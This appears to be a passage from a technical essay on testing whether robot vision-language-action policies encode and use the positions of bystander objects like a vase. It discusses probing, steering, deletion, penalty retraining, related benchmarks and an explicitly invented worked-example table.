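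The effect has to show in the arm's movement. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) shifted an object's encoded position in a vision-language model and measured the result with the same probe that supplied the direction of the shift. This confirms that the encoded position changed, but not that the model's output depends on it.

Jeong and colleagues measured movement while steering their robot for 2.4 seconds, updating the change to its activity each time it planned a new movement. Its hand ended 11.8 centimetres from the white mug without steering, 9 centimetres when they steered it closer and 20 when they steered it away. Steering it towards or away from the other mug changed the hand's distance from that mug by about 3 centimetres, although the robot still headed for the white one.

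This is good evidence that steering can control the arm, but weaker evidence that the agent normally uses the mug's position to move it. The researchers calculated the steering direction partly from the layers that produce the movements, so it would probably move the arm even if those layers did not normally use the mug's position. Copying activity from a real scene avoids this problem, because nobody chooses the change for its effect on the arm.

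Another common method is to delete the direction that a probe found and check whether performance drops. Jiang shows that this can mislead when a network stores the same information more than once. Suppose a network stores the vase's side in two units, and the probe reads the first. Deleting that unit disables the probe, but a new probe can read the second. If the arm relies on the second unit, its path does not change, and we would wrongly conclude that it does not need the information. In every case Jiang checked, a probe refitted after the deletion recovered the original accuracy.

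Researchers can fix this by deleting directions until no linear probe does better than guessing, then comparing the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, the full deletion removed 71% and 89% of the accuracy above chance, while random deletions removed less than 3%. In the vase example, researchers would check whether the robot starts hitting heavy vases that it used to avoid. This method deletes only what a linear probe can find, so a nonlinear representation of the vase might survive.

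Researchers should repeat these tests at several layers. In the pretrained models that Jiang studied, probes worked best several layers after the one where deletion did the most damage. Several layers may also carry the same information, as they seemed to in the language model that navigated mazes.

### Putting a cost on contact

A robot that uses the vase's position may still break the vase because nothing discourages it from doing so. To test this, we can add a penalty for touching the vase to the reward or the imitation loss and see whether the robot changes its behaviour. Adding "do not touch the vase" to the instruction is a poor substitute, since many policies respond weakly to wording.

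It is better to freeze the earlier layers and retrain only those that produce movement, with a penalty for touching the vase, because retraining the whole network might also teach it to represent vases. If the robot then touches the vase less and still fetches the cup, the frozen layers already carried enough information to avoid the vase. A second copy of the network should get the same extra training without the penalty, in case practice alone reduces contact.

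It also matters which objects the robot touches. *LIBERO-VPro* sorts trials by whether the gripper touched the target, the distractor, both or neither. This helps distinguish robots that mistook the distractor for the target from those that knocked it over while reaching for the target.

### Asking for the former bystander

A probe may locate the vase too roughly for a robot to grasp it. To test whether the network's information about the vase is good enough for another task, we can freeze the network, keep the instruction "fetch the cup", and train a new output layer to reach for the vase. We have to keep the old instruction because naming the vase would make it a target.

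A version of this test that needs little computation could borrow from Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*. They fitted two linear probes to frozen networks, one to predict whether a game frame brought a reward and the other to predict what an expert player would do. Across nine Atari games, networks that scored better on the probes, especially the reward probe, tended to produce better players after reinforcement learning. Each run of the reward probe took ten minutes, and the method needed up to 600 times less computation than training the players.

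A network could pass both of their tests without representing the vase, because neither the reward nor the expert's actions need to depend on it. But the expert probe is easy to adapt. If the expert is fetching the vase while the network is still instructed to fetch the cup, the probe measures whether the network represents the vase's position accurately enough to guide an arm.

Full retraining is still worthwhile, because probe scores do not always predict how useful a representation will be. In *Emergent Representations in Reinforcement Learning and Their Properties*, Wang (2020) trained agents to collect green fruit and avoid red fruit in four simulated rooms. Wang then froze their representations and reversed the rewards. For comparison, one agent used a frozen random network and another learned the new task from scratch.

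One agent had also learned to predict its own next internal state. Its representation was among the best for collecting red fruit, but a linear probe for fruit colour did particularly badly on it. The probe covered only one of the 12 fruit positions, which may explain part of the mismatch. Red fruit was also relevant to the original agents' goal, because they lost reward for collecting it.

### A worked example

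The numbers in this table are invented. Three robots each hit a light vase in 70% of episodes, so counting collisions cannot distinguish them. A linear probe predicts which quarter of the tabletop the vase is on, using the layer that feeds into the robot's movement unless the row states otherwise. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Measurement | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
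| Probe accuracy, vase as target | 90% | 91% | 92% |
| Probe accuracy, vase as bystander | 41% | 85% | 86% |
| Same probe, random labels for the cells | 33% | 36% | 35% |
| Vase as bystander, untrained network | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Vase, pretrained image encoder | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Shift in the arm's path after moving the encoded vase | 0.2 cm | 0.3 cm | 6.1 cm |
| Contact with a heavy vase in the way | 72% | 68% | 9% |
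| Contact with a light vase after retraining the last layers with a penalty | 67% | 18% | 11% |
| Success of a new output layer at reaching the vase | 12% | 74% | 78% |

With 400 test scenes, each probe score has a standard error of at most 2.5 points, so Robot A's 41% for the bystander is indistinguishable from the untrained network's 40%. The pretrained encoder located the vase well, so Robot A had the information and lost it before the layer that feeds the movement. A penalty on the last layers hardly helps, because they have too little information about the vase. The remedy is an auxiliary loss that makes the later layers keep information about bystander objects. If the pretrained encoder and every layer of the robot's network had also scored about 40%, it would be more likely that the network never encoded the vase, and the robot would need a better camera or better visual training.

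Robot B's network locates the bystander with 85% accuracy and a selectivity of 49 points, and a new output layer can use that information to reach the vase. But the arm does not use the encoded position, since its path barely changes when the encoded vase moves, and the robot hits even a heavy vase that blocks its way. Robot B needs demonstrations or rewards that make the best movement depend on the vase. The penalty works because it trains the last layers to use information they already receive.

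Robot C avoids the heavy vase, and its path bends when the vase's encoded position changes. It breaks the light vase because it isn't penalized for doing so, so it only needs a penalty. Retraining its last layers cut its contact with light vases to 11%.

### What existing evaluations cover

The closest existing evaluation is by Jiang and colleagues, who named each of six objects in turn in ten simulated scenes (60 combinations) and in six real scenes. They kept the starting scene fixed, as a role swap requires. However, they did not probe for the position of any object, and the arm usually kept going for the original target, so the new instruction usually left the robot's goal unchanged. A full test would need a policy that obeys the new instruction. The paper also cites two earlier 2026 studies, LIBERO-CF and LangGap, that found similar failures by changing instructions in fixed scenes.

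*WorldAug* (2026) tests each target with the other 11 objects in its set as distractors, so the same object can be the target in one trial and a distractor in another. It scores how far the robot gets through five stages of the task, from reaching the target to returning to its starting position. But the objects' positions change between trials, and the evaluation measures only behaviour.

Obstacle benchmarks don't use the same objects as both obstacles and targets. *RoboPRO* (2026), for example, puts items such as staplers and plant pots where the arm would normally move, but never makes them the goal. This tests avoidance well, because the robot cannot succeed by ignoring the obstacles. But if it hits a plant pot, we cannot tell whether it would have located the pot better as a target. SafeLIBERO has the same limitation.

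Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters, When?*, studied tasks in which objects' roles change within an episode. For example, a robot that moves an object into a container needs the object's position first and the container's later. They tested a small imitation policy that succeeded in 99.7% of trials on a clear table. With distractors added, it could still move objects but often failed to choose the right object or container. With three extra objects of the target's colour, it picked up the right one in only 39.2% of trials, though it usually finished the task when it did. With two extra containers of the right shape, it still picked up the object in 97.5% of trials but placed it correctly in only 33.9%.

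Their internal measurements also show why ignoring distractors is not enough. Training one policy on images with pasted-in distractors left its internal activity almost unchanged by clutter, but after picking up the object, the policy placed it correctly only 66.3% of the time. Another policy's activity changed slightly more in clutter but encoded the container's position more clearly, and that policy placed the object correctly every time. This is only a correlation, and the second policy also received pictures of its target. The researchers did not compare how well the network located the container before and after the container became relevant, but the same task would allow that.

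### Practical limits

A simulator provides exact object positions, but in a real kitchen researchers have to measure them. For their real robot, Chavan and colleagues marked the objects by hand in an initial image and then outlined them with a segmentation network. This locates an object in the image, but researchers would still need depth measurements to know how far it is from the arm. Simulated scenes avoid this problem, but a probe that works on them may not work on photographs.

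The number of measurements grows quickly with the number of objects. With six objects on the table, there are six instructions and 36 pairs of instruction and object, and the object is the target in only six of those pairs. The probes for each role must be given equal numbers of examples, or the bystander's probe will have an advantage. The robot must also learn to fetch every object in every scene, which requires many more demonstrations if the arm is real.

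Closed models can be tested only through their behaviour. *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test that requires knowing only whether each attempt succeeded. Researchers divide the table into cells and place a distractor at random points in each, while keeping the target and the task the same. They then map where the distractor is most likely to make the robot fail.

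Such a map shows that an object's position affects the outcome but not why. Researchers who can also record the arm's path can check whether it bends around a heavy vase but not a light one, which would point to a missing penalty. But if the arm hits both, they would need access to the network's activity to tell whether the network never encoded the vase, lost the information or failed to use it.
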